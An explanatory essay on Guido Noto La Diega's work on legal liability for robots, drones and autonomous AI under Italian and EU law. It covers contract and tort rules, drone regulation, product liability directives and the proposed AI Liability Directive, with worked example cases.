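# Guido Noto La Diega on liability for robots, drones and autonomous machines

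## Who must pay when a robot or drone causes harm, according to "Machine Rules"?

Guido Noto La Diega is a Sicilian-born legal scholar and professor of law, technology and innovation at the University of Strathclyde in Glasgow. Much of their work concerns who has a legal duty to compensate people harmed by robots, drones and connected devices. In 2016, as a lecturer at Northumbria University, they took up the question in a long article on Italian law.

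In *Machine Rules. Of Drones, Robots, and the Info-Capitalist Society*, Noto La Diega (2016) treated Italy as a possible model because it was one of the first countries to write rules specifically for drones. The article, published in the Italian Law Journal (volume 2, issue 2), also covers intellectual property and privacy. Only about six of its thirty-eight pages deal with liability, so Noto La Diega often names a rule without applying it.

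According to "Machine Rules", someone who has a contract with the machine's seller or provider can sue under that contract. Someone without a contract must usually prove that a person was at fault. But if a drone injures people on the ground, its operator must pay even if nobody was careless. When a machine decides for itself what to do, it may be hard to find anyone who must pay.

### Robots, drones and autonomy

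Noto La Diega starts from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) definition of a robot as a powered mechanism, programmable in two or more axes, which has a degree of autonomy and moves within its environment to perform intended tasks. ISO separates industrial robots from service robots, and the article deals only with service robots. Some writers add that robots must be interactive and adaptable. Noto La Diega disagrees because only robots built to work alongside people need to interact with them, and only "intelligent" robots adapt. That leaves autonomy as the one property all robots share.

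"Machine Rules" uses "autonomy" in a weak and a strong sense. In the weak sense, which is ISO's, a machine is autonomous if it can do its job from its own state and sensors without human intervention, like a vacuum cleaner that turns round at the wall. The strong sense is the word's original meaning, "the power to dictate laws to oneself", which Noto La Diega thinks machine learning is bringing back. Autonomy in this strong sense causes the legal trouble, though Noto La Diega accepts that many robots and drones don't have it.

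"Machine Rules" defines drones as "robots equipped with wings", a definition it calls unrefined but practical. Any law that applies to robots therefore applies to drones too, but drones also fall under aviation law. The Italian government's *Decreto Legislativo 15 marzo 2006, n. 151* (2006) counts remotely piloted aerial vehicles as aircraft under the Navigation Code, which governs both ships and aircraft.

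To decide whether new law is needed, Noto La Diega would ask whether each technology is really new, and then whether existing law can accommodate the problems it raises. This is a middle way between two approaches that Noto La Diega thinks legal scholars tend to take, and considers bad. Some announce a revolution and discard the traditional principles, while others insist that the technology is nothing new and that the old law will do. Noto La Diega expects solutions to come from a mixture of reinterpreting existing law, "soft law" such as codes of conduct, and designing machines to enforce the rules themselves, but thinks neither law nor technology will be enough alone.

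### Contract and tort

Under the Italian Civil Code, which Bravo quotes in the University of Bologna lecture *Responsabilità Civile*, obligations arise from contracts, unlawful acts, and any other act or fact that the legal system treats as creating an obligation. An unlawful act here is a tort, a wrong that gives the victim a claim even without a contract between the parties.

Suing for breach of contract is the easier route, according to Noto La Diega, because the buyer does not have to prove that the seller was negligent. The buyer can seek damages or an order that the seller do what was promised, and the Civil Code has a specific rule on harm caused by defects in goods sold. Sellers of robots and drones may write disclaimers into their contracts, but these may not be enforceable, especially against consumers.

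In the article's main example, the insurer Unipol offered customers a discount if they installed a black box whose sensors recorded their driving. Octo Telematics supplied the box under a *comodato*, a free loan. Under Article 1812 of the Civil Code, a lender must compensate the borrower for harm from a defect only if the lender knew of the defect and gave no warning. A driver injured by a fault that nobody at Octo had noticed would get nothing under that provision. So even if contract claims do not generally depend on negligence, they may depend on the lender's knowledge under the sort of contract through which people obtain connected devices.

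A passer-by has no contract and must rely on tort. Under the general rule, Article 2043, whoever intentionally or carelessly causes another person unjust harm must compensate them for it (sporteimpianti.it, *Estratti codice civile e penale*, 2024). This liability is based on fault, so the claimant must prove that the defendant acted intentionally or carelessly and that this caused unjust harm.

Noto La Diega rightly says that this is harder than suing on a contract, but overstates how hard. They write that Article 2043 requires intent and *colpa grave* (gross fault), but the article's wording contains no such requirement. Lecture slides from the University of Trieste's *Diritto Privato* course explain that ordinary fault is the rule in private law. Only certain special torts require intent, and the law often treats gross fault as equivalent to it. A pilot who looks away for a moment and drops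 a drone on a parked car has been careless, though perhaps not grossly so, and Article 2043 still gives the car's owner a claim.

Several special rules make a claim easier than it is under the general rule. Under Article 2049, employers and other principals are liable for torts committed by the people who work under them. If a courier company's pilot carelessly lets a parcel fall, the victim can sue the company. But this rule applies only if someone has committed a tort, which a machine acting on its own cannot do.

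Under Article 2050, anyone who harms others through an activity that is dangerous, either in itself or because of the equipment used, must pay unless they prove that they took all suitable measures to avoid the harm. Noto La Diega calls this a form of "objective", or strict, liability, meaning liability that does not depend on proof of fault. Claimants do not have to prove fault, but the rule is milder than full strict liability because defendants can avoid liability by proving they took sufficient precautions. It shifts the burden of proof to defendants and holds them to a demanding standard of care.

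The rule on things in custody goes further. Whoever has custody of a thing is liable for the harm it causes, unless they prove a fortuitous event. Taking precautions is not in itself a defence. Noto La Diega places this rule in Article 2052, which is about animals, but it is Article 2051 in the text that sporteimpianti.it reproduces. The error does not affect their argument.

### Why autonomy is the difficulty

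These rules do not need rethinking just because a machine was involved. If a pilot steers a drone into a window, the Civil Code is adequate because a person has caused harm by using a thing. Noto La Diega writes that "autonomy is the real question". Manufacturers now build machines that make decisions, learn from experience and behave in ways that nobody could have foreseen when they were made.

A delivery robot might learn, over some months, to save time by cutting across a café terrace. If it then knocks over a customer, who breaks a wrist and sues the manufacturer under Article 2043, the manufacturer will reply that it was not at fault, because no careful engineer would have predicted the shortcut. It will add that its design did not cause the injury, because the robot made the decision later, from data the manufacturer never saw. Noto La Diega puts most weight on this second reply, arguing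 that autonomous decisions make it increasingly hard to establish a causal link to anyone.

The customer may also have sued the wrong company. Noto La Diega asks whether "the person behind the machine" is the hardware manufacturer or the software developer. He also asks what happens if the harm arose from the machine's interaction with a third party's software or with another machine. The robot itself cannot be the defendant, because it has no legal personality and so cannot owe anyone money.

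Noto La Diega and Bezerra later gave technical reasons for the same worry in *Can there be responsible AI without AI liability?* (2024). Bezerra, a computer scientist, wrote the technical part. Modern systems depend on data, which has made their supply chain long and intricate. This worsens what the article calls the "many-hands problem", in which many people contribute to the result and it is difficult to single out one of them. Deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks, also hides, in practice, how a system reached its decision. Claimants who cannot find out why a machine acted as it did will struggle to show whose mistake led to the harm.

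How serious the problem is depends on which rule the claimant uses, and Noto La Diega does not work through the rules. If the café customer sues the delivery company under Article 2051 instead of suing the manufacturer, the customer has to show that the robot caused the injury and that the company had custody of the robot, but not which programmer made the mistake. The company might argue that the shortcut was unforeseeable and therefore a fortuitous event. The customer can reply that the shortcut came from the robot itself and not from an outside accident, which seems the better argument. The company might have more success in denying custody if the manufacturer could change the robot's behaviour remotely and the company could not.

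So the gap looks narrower than the article suggests for people injured by a machine with a known keeper. It is wide when the victim, or the keeper who has paid the victim, wants to claim against the developer. Noto La Diega proposes a general system of compulsory insurance and simpler, fairer contracts. In the meantime, they would rely on product liability, the special rules on harm from defective products.

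### Pilots, operators and the drone regulation

Drones are also subject to their own rules. ENAC, Italy's civil aviation authority, adopted its first drone regulation in December 2013 and a second edition in July 2015, which it amended in December 2015. ENAC's *Mezzi aerei a pilotaggio remoto* (2015) covered remotely piloted aircraft weighing up to 150 kilograms at take-off and research aircraft of any weight. It did not cover state drones, balloons or most indoor flights.

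ENAC also excluded drones that fly themselves, which it defined as systems that do not allow the pilot to intervene in the flight in real time. Noto La Diega calls this decision "commendable". They reason that the main liability risks come from autonomous systems, and that the security of such systems was not yet good enough. The praise is odd, because they also describe the exclusion as leaving autonomous flight "unregulated", which is not the same as forbidding it. Unless another rule kept those drones on the ground, the drones with the greatest risks would have been subject to the fewest duties.

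For the drones it covered, the regulation divided responsibility between the remote pilot and the operator. The pilot commanded the aircraft and, on flights within sight, had final responsibility for judging whether weather, sunlight and obstacles allowed continuous visual contact. The operator had to protect the drone and its radio link against unlawful interference, and keep unauthorised people away from the flying area, the control station and the place of storage. Critical operations needed ENAC's authorisation, while a declaration was enough for the others. From July 2016 each drone also had to carry an electronic device that transmitted data about the flight and the drone's owner or operator. Noto La Diega welcomed the device because nobody can allocate responsibility for an unidentifiable drone, and thought the earlier requirement of a plate fixed to the drone was inadequate.

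"Machine Rules" names the remote pilot as the main person responsible, citing Article 20 of the Navigation Code, which actually concerns consular supervision of Italian shipping abroad. The pilot may be the main person responsible for the conduct of the flight, but the operator must compensate people harmed on the ground. The operator, in Italian the *esercente*, is the person entitled to operate the aircraft. A hobbyist is often both operator and pilot, but when a company employs the pilot, the company is the operator. Under a rule quoted in the Italian government's decree, an owner who lends or rents out an aircraft for no more than fourteen days remains the operator, and the borrower or renter is liable alongside the owner for harm to third parties.

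Under the drone regulation, nobody could fly a drone without third-party insurance of at least the minimum set by EU Regulation 785/2004. Noto La Diega sees no reason to limit that duty to drones. They add that complying with the drone regulation and technical standards is a good defence to many claims, but may not help a defendant who faces strict liability.

Most of ENAC's rules have since given way to European ones. In December 2015 the EU's aviation agency, EASA, made 27 proposals for common drone rules, which divided flights into three categories by risk. Flights in the lowest-risk category, "open", would need no advance approval of the drone's design, operator or pilot. The EU built on this scheme in Delegated Regulation 2019/945 and Implementing Regulation 2019/947, the second of which has applied since 31 December 2020. Unlike ENAC's rules, these regulations also cover autonomous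 flights, for which an operator can seek authorisation outside the open category. But they are safety rules, and they leave it largely to national law to decide who compensates the victim.

### Damage on the ground

In Italy, according to Noto La Diega, Article 965 of the Navigation Code makes the operator strictly liable for harm that an aircraft causes to people and property on the ground, even in a case of force majeure (an overwhelming outside event, such as a sudden violent storm). The operator is not liable if it proves that the victim was at fault, and it owes nothing for harm that a diligent victim would have avoided. Noto La Diega also describes a cap on liability that depends on the aircraft's weight, and a one-year limit for bringing a claim, compared with five years for torts in general.

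This was no longer the law, because the Italian government had replaced the whole title by decree in 2006, rewriting Articles 965 to 972 and repealing Articles 973 to 980. The new text is in Normattiva's *Approvazione del testo definitivo del Codice della navigazione* (1942), the official online version of the code as it stood on 1 August 2016, four months before the journal accepted the article. The oversight is surprising, because Noto La Diega cites the same decree for the definition of an aircraft.

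Under the new Article 965, the operator's liability for damage on the ground follows the international rules in force in Italy. The main one is the 1952 Rome Convention, under which the victim has to prove only that an aircraft in flight, or something falling from it, caused the damage. "Machine Rules" is therefore still right on the central point, that the operator pays without proof of fault. Small drones may be an exception, because Article 965 extends the international rules to damage in Italy by aircraft registered there, and a drone that carries only an identification plate may not count as registered. Its victim might have to rely on the Civil Code instead.

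The cap on an operator's total liability has also changed, and is now the minimum insurance cover that EU law prescribes for each accident. For aircraft under 500 kilograms, this is 750,000 special drawing rights (the International Monetary Fund's unit of account), or somewhat under a million euros. The injured person can also claim directly from the insurer. The insurer must pay even if the operator caused the harm on purpose, but can then recover the money from the operator.

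### Two drones and a passer-by

Noto La Diega uses the old Article 978 to work out what happens if two drones collide and fall, injuring a passer-by. The rule for dividing the loss is now in Article 968, but the result is the same.

Suppose the operators are Anna and Bruno, and the passer-by's damages come to €90,000. Anna and Bruno are jointly and severally liable, so the passer-by can demand the full amount from either of them. The passer-by chooses Bruno, who pays.

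Fault matters only when the operators divide the loss between themselves, according to how serious each one's fault was and the extent of its consequences. If a court finds Anna's share to be twice Bruno's on both counts, she must bear €60,000 and he €30,000, so Bruno recovers €60,000 from her. If the court cannot establish who was at fault or how seriously, or if the cause was force majeure, they share the loss equally and Bruno recovers €45,000.

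Under Article 970, Bruno loses his claim against Anna if he does not notify her of the passer-by's demand within three months. Even if he does, he has only a year from the date of payment to pursue the claim.

| What happens after Bruno pays €90,000 | Anna finally bears | Bruno finally bears |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fault two to one against Anna | €60,000 | €30,000 |
| Fault cannot be established | €45,000 | €45,000 |
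| Fault two to one, but Bruno misses the three-month deadline | €0 | €90,000 |

The passer-by receives €90,000 in every row. If Anna is bankrupt, that is Bruno's problem.

If Anna's drone had been choosing its own path and the same rules applied, the passer-by's claim would be no harder, because it doesn't depend on explaining the collision. The dispute between Anna and Bruno would be harder to settle. A court might find Anna at fault for putting such a machine in the air, or it might be unable to establish fault and divide the loss equally. But the same rules may not apply. Article 743 of the Navigation Code defines aircraft as machines for transporting people or things by air, and also includes remotely piloted vehicles. A self-flying parcel drone fits the first description, while a self-flying camera drone arguably fits neither.

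## Can product liability cover software and machines that learn?

Noto La Diega considered product liability "imperfect" but the most suitable regime available until Italy had general compulsory insurance. The regime comes from the 1985 directive (85/374/EEC), the EU's first product liability law, which Italy applies through its Consumer Code. A victim must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused harm, but not that anyone was careless. The victim also does not have to identify which engineer or supplier made the mistake, because the manufacturer of the finished machine is liable.

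Product liability is imperfect because it compensates only some losses, and only when a defect caused them. In 2016 it was also unclear whether a defect in a machine's software counted. Noto La Diega thought it did, but wanted lawmakers to update the directive and the Consumer Code.

A footnote in "Machine Rules" qualifies the claim that this liability is strict. In July 2015 Italy's highest civil court, the Court of Cassation, read the regime as one of presumed fault, which the manufacturer can rebut by proving there was no defect. Noto La Diega considers this inconsistent with *Boston Scientific*, which the Court of Justice of the EU had decided that March. In that case, some pacemakers and implantable defibrillators had a defect that could drain their batteries early, and health insurers claimed the cost of operations. The Court of Justice held that if products in a series have a potential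 defect, a court may treat any one of them as defective without proof that it was faulty. An operation to replace the device also counts as damage if it is necessary to overcome the defect.

The Italian judgment and *Boston Scientific* conflict less than the footnote suggests, because the first concerns the basis of liability and the second concerns the meaning of "defect". They conflict if a manufacturer offers to prove that a patient's particular pacemaker worked properly, which might be a defence under the Italian approach but may be irrelevant after *Boston Scientific*. "Presumed fault" is an odd label, since a manufacturer that can escape liability only by disproving the defect gains nothing by proving that it was careful.

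### The thermostat and its contracts

Noto La Diega's view of software came from work with Ian Walden, a law professor at Queen Mary University of London. In *Contracting for the 'Internet of Things'*, Noto La Diega and Walden (2016) studied the legal documents for the Nest, an internet-connected thermostat sold by a Google company. A British customer who wanted to know everyone's rights and duties had to read at least thirteen of them. Irish law governed the sale of the device, while Californian law governed the software and services. The warranty excluded software, "even if packaged or sold with the product".

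Customers cannot divide the Nest thermostat into separate hardware, software and services. Nest told owners who rejected its terms of service to disconnect the device, which meant they could lose most of its functions. Noto La Diega and Walden concluded that a connected device is an "inextricable mixture of hardware, software, data and services", and that the law may need a new concept of "product" that covers the whole mixture. Otherwise the hardware manufacturer can blame the software developer, or either of them can blame the company that runs the service.

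In chapter 4 of *Internet of Things and the Law* (2023), Noto La Diega applied the same argument to Amazon's Echo speaker. Amazon's warranty covered only the hardware, although an Echo is of little use without the Alexa voice assistant. The argument works well for software inside a device, but less well for an app bought separately, because the app can be separated from the hardware it runs on.

### Are software, services and data products?

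The 1985 directive defines products as all movables and includes electricity. Critics of a wide reading argue that its drafters had tangible goods in mind, because electricity is the only intangible product they mentioned and the damage they covered is the kind that physical goods typically cause. On this view, the directive covers software supplied on a disc or working as a component of a physical product, but not a program with no physical form.

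Noto La Diega replies that the directive's definition of a product does not require it to be tangible. In 1988 Lord Cockfield, answering a written question on behalf of the European Commission, said that the directive applied to software just as it did to handicraft and artistic products. Noto La Diega also appeals to the purpose of strict liability, which is partly to place the cost of accidents on whoever can best control the risk. A company that monitors and updates its devices remotely has far more control after the sale than a manufacturer had in 1985.

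Noto La Diega and Walden add that excluding software would make product liability obsolete. That is a good reason to amend the directive, but a weaker reason for a court to reinterpret it. When they wrote, no European case had applied the directive directly to software.

Lawyers usually took the EU's product liability directive to exclude services, including machine learning that runs in the cloud, and its drafters did not design it for hazards from data. Noto La Diega argues that a service or data embedded in a product should count as part of it, but accepts that the EU would have to change the law to cover services and data "as such".

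### What the victim must prove

The 1985 directive works better for long supply chains. A "producer" may be the manufacturer of the finished product, the manufacturer of a component, or a company that puts its name or trade mark on the product. Importers into the EU are liable too. If the victim cannot identify the producer, the supplier is liable unless it names the producer or its own supplier within a reasonable time. Noto La Diega thinks this suits connected devices very well, since no company can avoid liability by arguing that its supply chain is complex.

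Proving the defect is harder. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, whatever a particular buyer expected. Noto La Diega argues that *Boston Scientific* makes defects easier to prove for connected devices in general, because a claimant can now rely on a potential for failure. But the Court's reasoning depended on the function of the implants and the vulnerability of the patients, who could expect a failure rate close to zero. A court may not hold a thermostat to the same standard. Still, the ruling could fit software well, since a bug in one robot is probably in every robot that runs the same version.

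The victim must also prove causation. In *Hufford v Samsung*, an English case, the claimant could not prove that a fridge-freezer had caused the fire in his home. The Court of Justice was more generous in *Sanofi Pasteur* (2017), where medical research neither established nor ruled out a link between a vaccine and a disease. It allowed national courts to find for the claimant on "serious, specific and consistent evidence". Noto La Diega concludes that the threshold is "relatively low". This is hard to reconcile with a Commission finding they cite, that failure to prove causation is the main reason European courts reject product liability claims.

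Damage means death, personal injury, or harm to property other than the product itself. For private property, Article 9 of the 1985 directive sets a lower threshold of 500 ECU (now euros) to keep small claims out of court. The book, like the article with Walden, mistakenly describes €500 as the maximum a victim can recover. If a robot crushes a €2,000 laptop and national law deducts the threshold, the owner recovers €1,500, rather than the €500 that such a maximum would allow.

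### Two defences

Producers cannot exclude this liability by contract, but they have several defences. Noto La Diega thinks two of them matter most for connected devices.

The "development risk" defence protects a producer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available when it put the product into circulation. The test is the most advanced accessible knowledge, whatever the industry's normal practice. The 1985 directive let member states exclude the defence, as Finland and Luxembourg did. Noto La Diega expects companies to argue that complex software fails in unpredictable ways. Victims can answer that connected devices produce huge amounts of data that help predict failures, and Noto La Diega finds this answer decisive. But much of that data comes from devices already in use, so it may reveal a defect in time for later models but too late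 to count against the producer of the first ones.

The "later defect" defence protects a producer if the defect probably did not exist when it put the product into circulation. The defence exists because a manufacturer loses control of its products when it sells them, but Noto La Diega points out that this is no longer true of a company that can alter a device from its own servers. The defence fits even less well when the device contains AI that goes on learning after the sale. Noto La Diega therefore wanted the EU to stop treating the moment of circulation as decisive.

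### The lawsuits that did not come

Noto La Diega and Walden thought that connected devices might revive product liability. *Boston Scientific* had just made some claims easier, and the market for such devices was growing fast. They called this only a "possibility" and noted that much would depend on access to justice, including class actions.

In 2023 Noto La Diega reported that the predicted revival of product liability had "not materialised yet", and suggested that the 1985 directive might be unfit for purpose. A year later Noto La Diega and Bezerra accepted in a footnote that the prediction had proved inaccurate, and wrote that product liability was seldom litigated in Europe.

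A shortage of lawsuits could have causes other than a fault in the directive. Connected devices may have injured few people, or manufacturers may have settled. Some victims may have found it easier to sue the seller for breach of contract, which, according to the book, will often be the broader remedy. The evidence should improve, because the EU's new law requires member states to publish final appeal judgments and the Commission to collect them in a public database.

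### A robot that changes after the sale

That law is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected in May 2026. The 1985 directive continues to govern earlier products.

Suppose a manufacturer sells a delivery robot to a courier company in March 2025. In October the manufacturer sends the robot a software update that changes how its cameras detect people. A week later, at dusk, the robot fails to stop for a pedestrian, Carla, and breaks her ankle.

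Under the 1985 directive, Carla can sue the manufacturer even though she bought nothing from it. A robot that drives into pedestrians is less safe than people are entitled to expect. But the evidence about the update is on the manufacturer's computers, and the directive gives her no right to see it. The manufacturer can also raise the later defect defence by showing that the robot detected people properly until October.

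Carla could easily lose, but she might reply that the update was itself a defective product, put into circulation in October. The court would then have to accept that software without a physical form can be a product. Or she might argue that the robot was defective from the start because it could install an unsafe update, but she would need evidence about its design.

Suppose all this happens two years later, so the 2024 directive applies. The manufacturer can no longer use the later defect defence, because the defect came from a software update within its control. If Carla presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the robot was defective. The court must also presume this if Carla shows that an obvious malfunction injured her while the robot was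 in ordinary use. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions, but that looks difficult here.

Even if the manufacturer bought the camera software from another company, the manufacturer would still be liable to Carla for a defective component built into the robot, and she could sue the software company as well. If the software company is small enough, the manufacturer may have agreed by contract not to recover the money from it, but that agreement would not affect Carla.

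If the robot had learned the dangerous behaviour by itself, without an update, Carla's position would be much the same. The 2024 directive requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning when deciding whether it is defective. A manufacturer keeps "control" as long as it can supply updates, even if it sends none, so a defect that develops as the software learns would seem to be within the manufacturer's control. The defence might still apply if the manufacturer had no way to update the robot.

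It is harder to say which directive applies if the manufacturer sold the robot in 2025 but sent the update in 2027. The 1985 directive governs the robot, but Carla could argue that the update was a separate product, placed on the market in 2027 and so covered by the 2024 directive. The articles of the 2024 directive do not settle the point.

### What the EU granted

The 2024 directive makes many of the changes requested in the book, but this does not show that Noto La Diega influenced it. The Commission had been examining the same problems since at least 2018, and the book draws heavily on its reports.

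| Issue | Noto La Diega's position in the book | The 2024 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Include it expressly, whether embedded or not | Granted, except for non-commercial open-source software |
| Services | Include them as such | Partly granted, for digital services that a product needs in order to perform a function |
| Data | Include it as such | Not granted, but victims can claim for lost or corrupted data |
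| Non-material damage | Include it expressly | Granted only as far as national law allows |
| Burden of proof | Reports calls to reverse it, without clearly endorsing them | Stays with the victim, but with presumptions and disclosure of evidence |
| Updates and control | Cover defects that arise after the sale | Granted while the manufacturer keeps control |

The new EU product liability directive defines software as a product. One of its recitals treats developers of software, including AI systems, as manufacturers, according to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024), a news item on the directive's publication.

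The new rule on services is close to the idea of an "inextricable mixture". A digital service counts as a component if the product could not perform one of its functions without it. Alexa would qualify when it runs on an Echo, as would a remote navigation service that steers a delivery robot. Being digital is not enough to make a standalone service a product.

The definition of a product includes digital manufacturing files, such as a template for a 3D printer, but not data in general. A faulty map loaded into a robot might still count as a component, because components can be intangible. Victims can also claim for the destruction or corruption of data, unless they use the data for professional purposes.

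Noto La Diega had supported the European Consumer Organisation's request to expressly include non-material damage, such as pain and distress. The EU did so, but only for losses that national law already compensates, so the amount of compensation may still depend on where the accident happened. The EU also added medically recognised psychological harm to the definition of personal injury and dropped the €500 threshold, which the book had misread.

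The EU eased the burden of proof considerably but did not reverse it. Besides the presumptions that help Carla, a court must presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. The book had reported a similar proposal from a Commission expert group to shift the burden to companies that broke cybersecurity rules. A court must also presume a defect, causation or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect, causation or both are likely. This could help people injured by machines whose decisions nobody can easily explain, although courts will have a lot of room to decide what counts as "excessively difficult" and "likely".

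The largest change is to the manufacturer's responsibility after the sale. Courts can now judge a product's safety as of the moment the product left the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer may also be liable for failing to supply an update needed for safety, though a product is not defective merely because a better version exists. The development risk defence remains, but the relevant knowledge now includes what people could discover while the manufacturer still controlled the product. Data from devices in use, on which Noto La Diega relied, can therefore count against the manufacturer.

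Noto La Diega also criticised the rule that ends all claims ten years after a product enters circulation, arguing that it might breach the right of access to a court if a disease takes longer than that to appear. The 2024 directive keeps the ten-year limit but extends it to twenty-five years for personal injuries that are slow to emerge.

The reform still requires the victim to prove a defect. Cevolani (2025), in *La nuova disciplina europea della responsabilità per danno da prodotti difettosi*, finds it largely inspired by the previous regime, differing mainly in its treatment of digital products and in making proof easier.

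### Italy's transposition

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring their laws into line. Italy's parliament delegated the task to the government in March 2026, and the cabinet gave preliminary approval to a draft decree on 4 August, according to the Italian Government's *Atto del Governo n. 434* (2026). On 16 September the Justice Committee of the Chamber of Deputies was still hearing evidence on the draft from a consumer group, lawyers and law professors, as recorded in Radio Radicale's *Commissione Giustizia della Camera* (2026).

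If Italy transposed the 2024 directive late, someone like Carla could not rely on its rules directly against a private manufacturer in the meantime, because directives bind member states. She could only ask the court to interpret existing Italian law, as far as possible, in line with the directive.

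## Why do they want liability without fault for autonomous machines?

Even under the 2024 directive, a victim must prove a defect, but a machine can injure someone without a provable defect. Two proposals in Noto La Diega's "Machine Rules" would help in such cases.

One proposal is compulsory insurance for machines in general, modelled on the insurance Italian drivers must have. It would protect victims from defendants who cannot pay. But a liability insurer pays only what its customer owes, so insurance does not help if nobody is liable. Car insurance works because Italian law already presumes the driver is liable. Compulsory insurance for robots would need a similar rule, or a policy that pays regardless of who was responsible, and Noto La Diega does not say which they mean.

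The other proposal, in a footnote, does say who should pay, but only for driverless cars.

### The Tesla death

In late June 2016 Tesla announced that a man had died while his car was in Autopilot mode. The sensors had failed to recognise the white side of a trailer against a bright sky. Tesla required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel so they could override the car. Noto La Diega points out that the company could therefore argue that the driver should have seen the trailer himself.

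They expected a different answer for truly driverless cars, where the manufacturer should pay even if the driver, or the driver's family, cannot prove that the manufacturer or the software developer was at fault. Noto La Diega thought regulators should allow such cars, because tests suggested that they had far fewer accidents than human drivers.

Noto La Diega chooses the manufacturer for two reasons. It is the strongest party in the supply chain, economically and contractually, and it has the most direct control over the software, because driverless cars will probably be closed systems for security reasons. The second reason is better because many companies could afford to pay, but the one that controls the software can also prevent further accidents.

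The footnote calls this rule "presumptive strict liability", which leaves it unclear whether a manufacturer could avoid liability by proving it had been careful. If it could, the rule would only reverse the burden of proof, and a family might still get no compensation when a carefully designed car crashed because it misread the sky.

### Regulation before harm and compensation after it

By 2024 Noto La Diega wanted strict liability for AI in general. Noto La Diega and Bezerra argue in their article on AI liability that there can be no responsible or safe AI without clear rules on who compensates victims.

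They think European debate has focused too much on the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, adopted in 2024. The Act mostly works before harm occurs. Providers of "high-risk" systems must assess and reduce the risks, where risk means the probability of harm combined with its severity. The Act does not cover liability. In June 2026 the European Parliament approved measures to simplify the Act but kept its risk-based approach, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026).

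Noto La Diega and Bezerra reply that safety rules have never prevented every accident, which is why people have needed to sue. By June 2024 a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, had recorded more than 11,000 AI incidents and hazards. Tort law compensates people after they are harmed, and the prospect of paying gives companies a reason to take care beforehand.

Most supporters of the AI Act would accept this, and the Commission planned liability rules alongside the Act. The disagreement is over whether victims should have to prove fault.

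Noto La Diega and Bezerra believe that fault is a poor test of liability for generative AI because its behaviour is hard to predict. Large language models can perform tasks nobody trained them for. Their behaviour may change when developers update them with new data, and one model may serve so many purposes that nobody can list the possible harms in advance. Autonomous agents, which use such models to carry out complex tasks for people, are even harder to predict.

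Fault usually depends on what people could have foreseen. English courts, for example, normally treat unpredictable harm as too remote to compensate. If nobody could have predicted what an agent would do, it is hard to find anyone who breached a duty to prevent it.

This is a good argument, but it proves less than they suggest, because a company can foresee a type of harm without being able to predict each instance. A company that lets an agent make payments from customers' accounts cannot know which payment will go wrong, but it should know that some will. A court could find the company careless if it didn't set a spending limit. Fault-based liability fails when the company took every reasonable precaution and the agent still caused harm.

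### How the AI Liability Directive would have worked

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022. It would have kept fault-based liability but made fault and causation easier to prove. Article 3 would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and Article 4 would have let them presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and what the AI system did or failed to do.

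Suppose Elena, who is 58, calls an ambulance because she has nausea and pain in her jaw. The emergency service uses AI software to rank calls by urgency, and the software ranks hers low. The ambulance takes seventy minutes, and she suffers permanent heart damage. She suspects the software company trained the system mostly on calls from men, whose symptoms can differ from women's.

Elena asks the company for its records on the training data, and it refuses. She can now ask a court to order disclosure, even before she sues. She must identify the system and present enough facts to make her claim plausible. The system must also be high-risk, which is easy to show here because the AI Act lists systems that rank emergency calls. The court can order only what is necessary and proportionate, and must consider the company's trade secrets.

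If Elena sues and the company disobeys an order to disclose evidence, the court must presume that the company breached its duty of care in the way the evidence would have helped to prove. The company can rebut this presumption.

Suppose instead that the company obeys, and the records show that nearly all the callers were men. Elena can now prove fault, because the AI Act requires suitable training data and the proposal counts a breach of that duty as fault. But she cannot show how the bad data led to the low ranking, because nobody can trace how the system produced it. Under Article 4, the court can presume the link if it is reasonably likely that the data influenced the ranking. The company could rebut this by showing that the system ranks men with the same symptoms just as low. It could also block the presumption by proving that Elena had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise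 to prove the link herself.

Elena must still prove that the low ranking caused her heart damage, because the proposal includes no presumption of causation. The company may argue that the damage happened before she called, or that no ambulance was free.

If the records had shown balanced data and thorough testing, her fault-based claim would probably fail, even if everyone agreed that the ranking was wrong and had injured her. She might still argue under the 2024 directive that the software was defective.

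### Objections to the proposal

Noto La Diega and Bezerra think the proposal would have left victims with too much to prove. To get evidence disclosed, a victim has to name the right system and the right company, which is difficult when many companies contributed. Disclosure covers only high-risk systems, and a provider can dispute that its system is high-risk. A defendant might also withhold evidence until the court applies the presumption, then produce it. American rules are stricter with defendants in one respect, because a party that withholds privileged information must say so and describe what it is withholding.

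Noto La Diega and Bezerra also criticise the proposal's narrow scope. The Commission had left fault and damage largely to national law because the concepts differ so much between countries. They argue that these differences are the reason to harmonise the law. The proposal also set only minimum rules, so countries could keep rules that favour victims more, such as Article 2050 of Italy's Civil Code, on dangerous activities. They welcome this, but would have preferred the EU to base its own rule on Article 2050.

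They suspect that the proposal would have indirectly changed the meaning of fault. In Italy, fault includes negligence, recklessness, incompetence and breach of legal rules. The proposal required breach of a duty of care "directly intended to protect against the damage", which they take to cover only some breaches of legal rules. For instance, failing to keep the documents the AI Act requires would not count. But the proposal also recognised duties of care under national law, and a court might well include the general duty not to injure people carelessly.

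Noto La Diega and Bezerra count six requirements for the presumption of a causal link, three of them "hidden", and ask why the EU did not simply presume the link and let defendants rebut it. The count is misleading, because in the Commission's text no claim against a company had to meet all six, and Elena would have faced four. The requirement that the link be "excessively difficult" to prove applied only to systems that were not high-risk. The exception for accessible evidence applied only to high-risk systems, and the last requirement applied only to people who used AI for personal purposes.

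They object most fundamentally to the proposal's concept of risk, which comes from the AI Act. Risk helps lawmakers decide who should take precautions, but tort law deals with harm that has already happened, and an injury such as a broken leg is just as painful when the system that caused it was officially low-risk.

They accept that risk can justify strict liability, as it does for defective products and dangerous activities, but they reject liability that varies with how risky the system is. This is hard to reconcile with their admiration for Article 2050, which applies only to dangerous activities.

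### The case for strict liability

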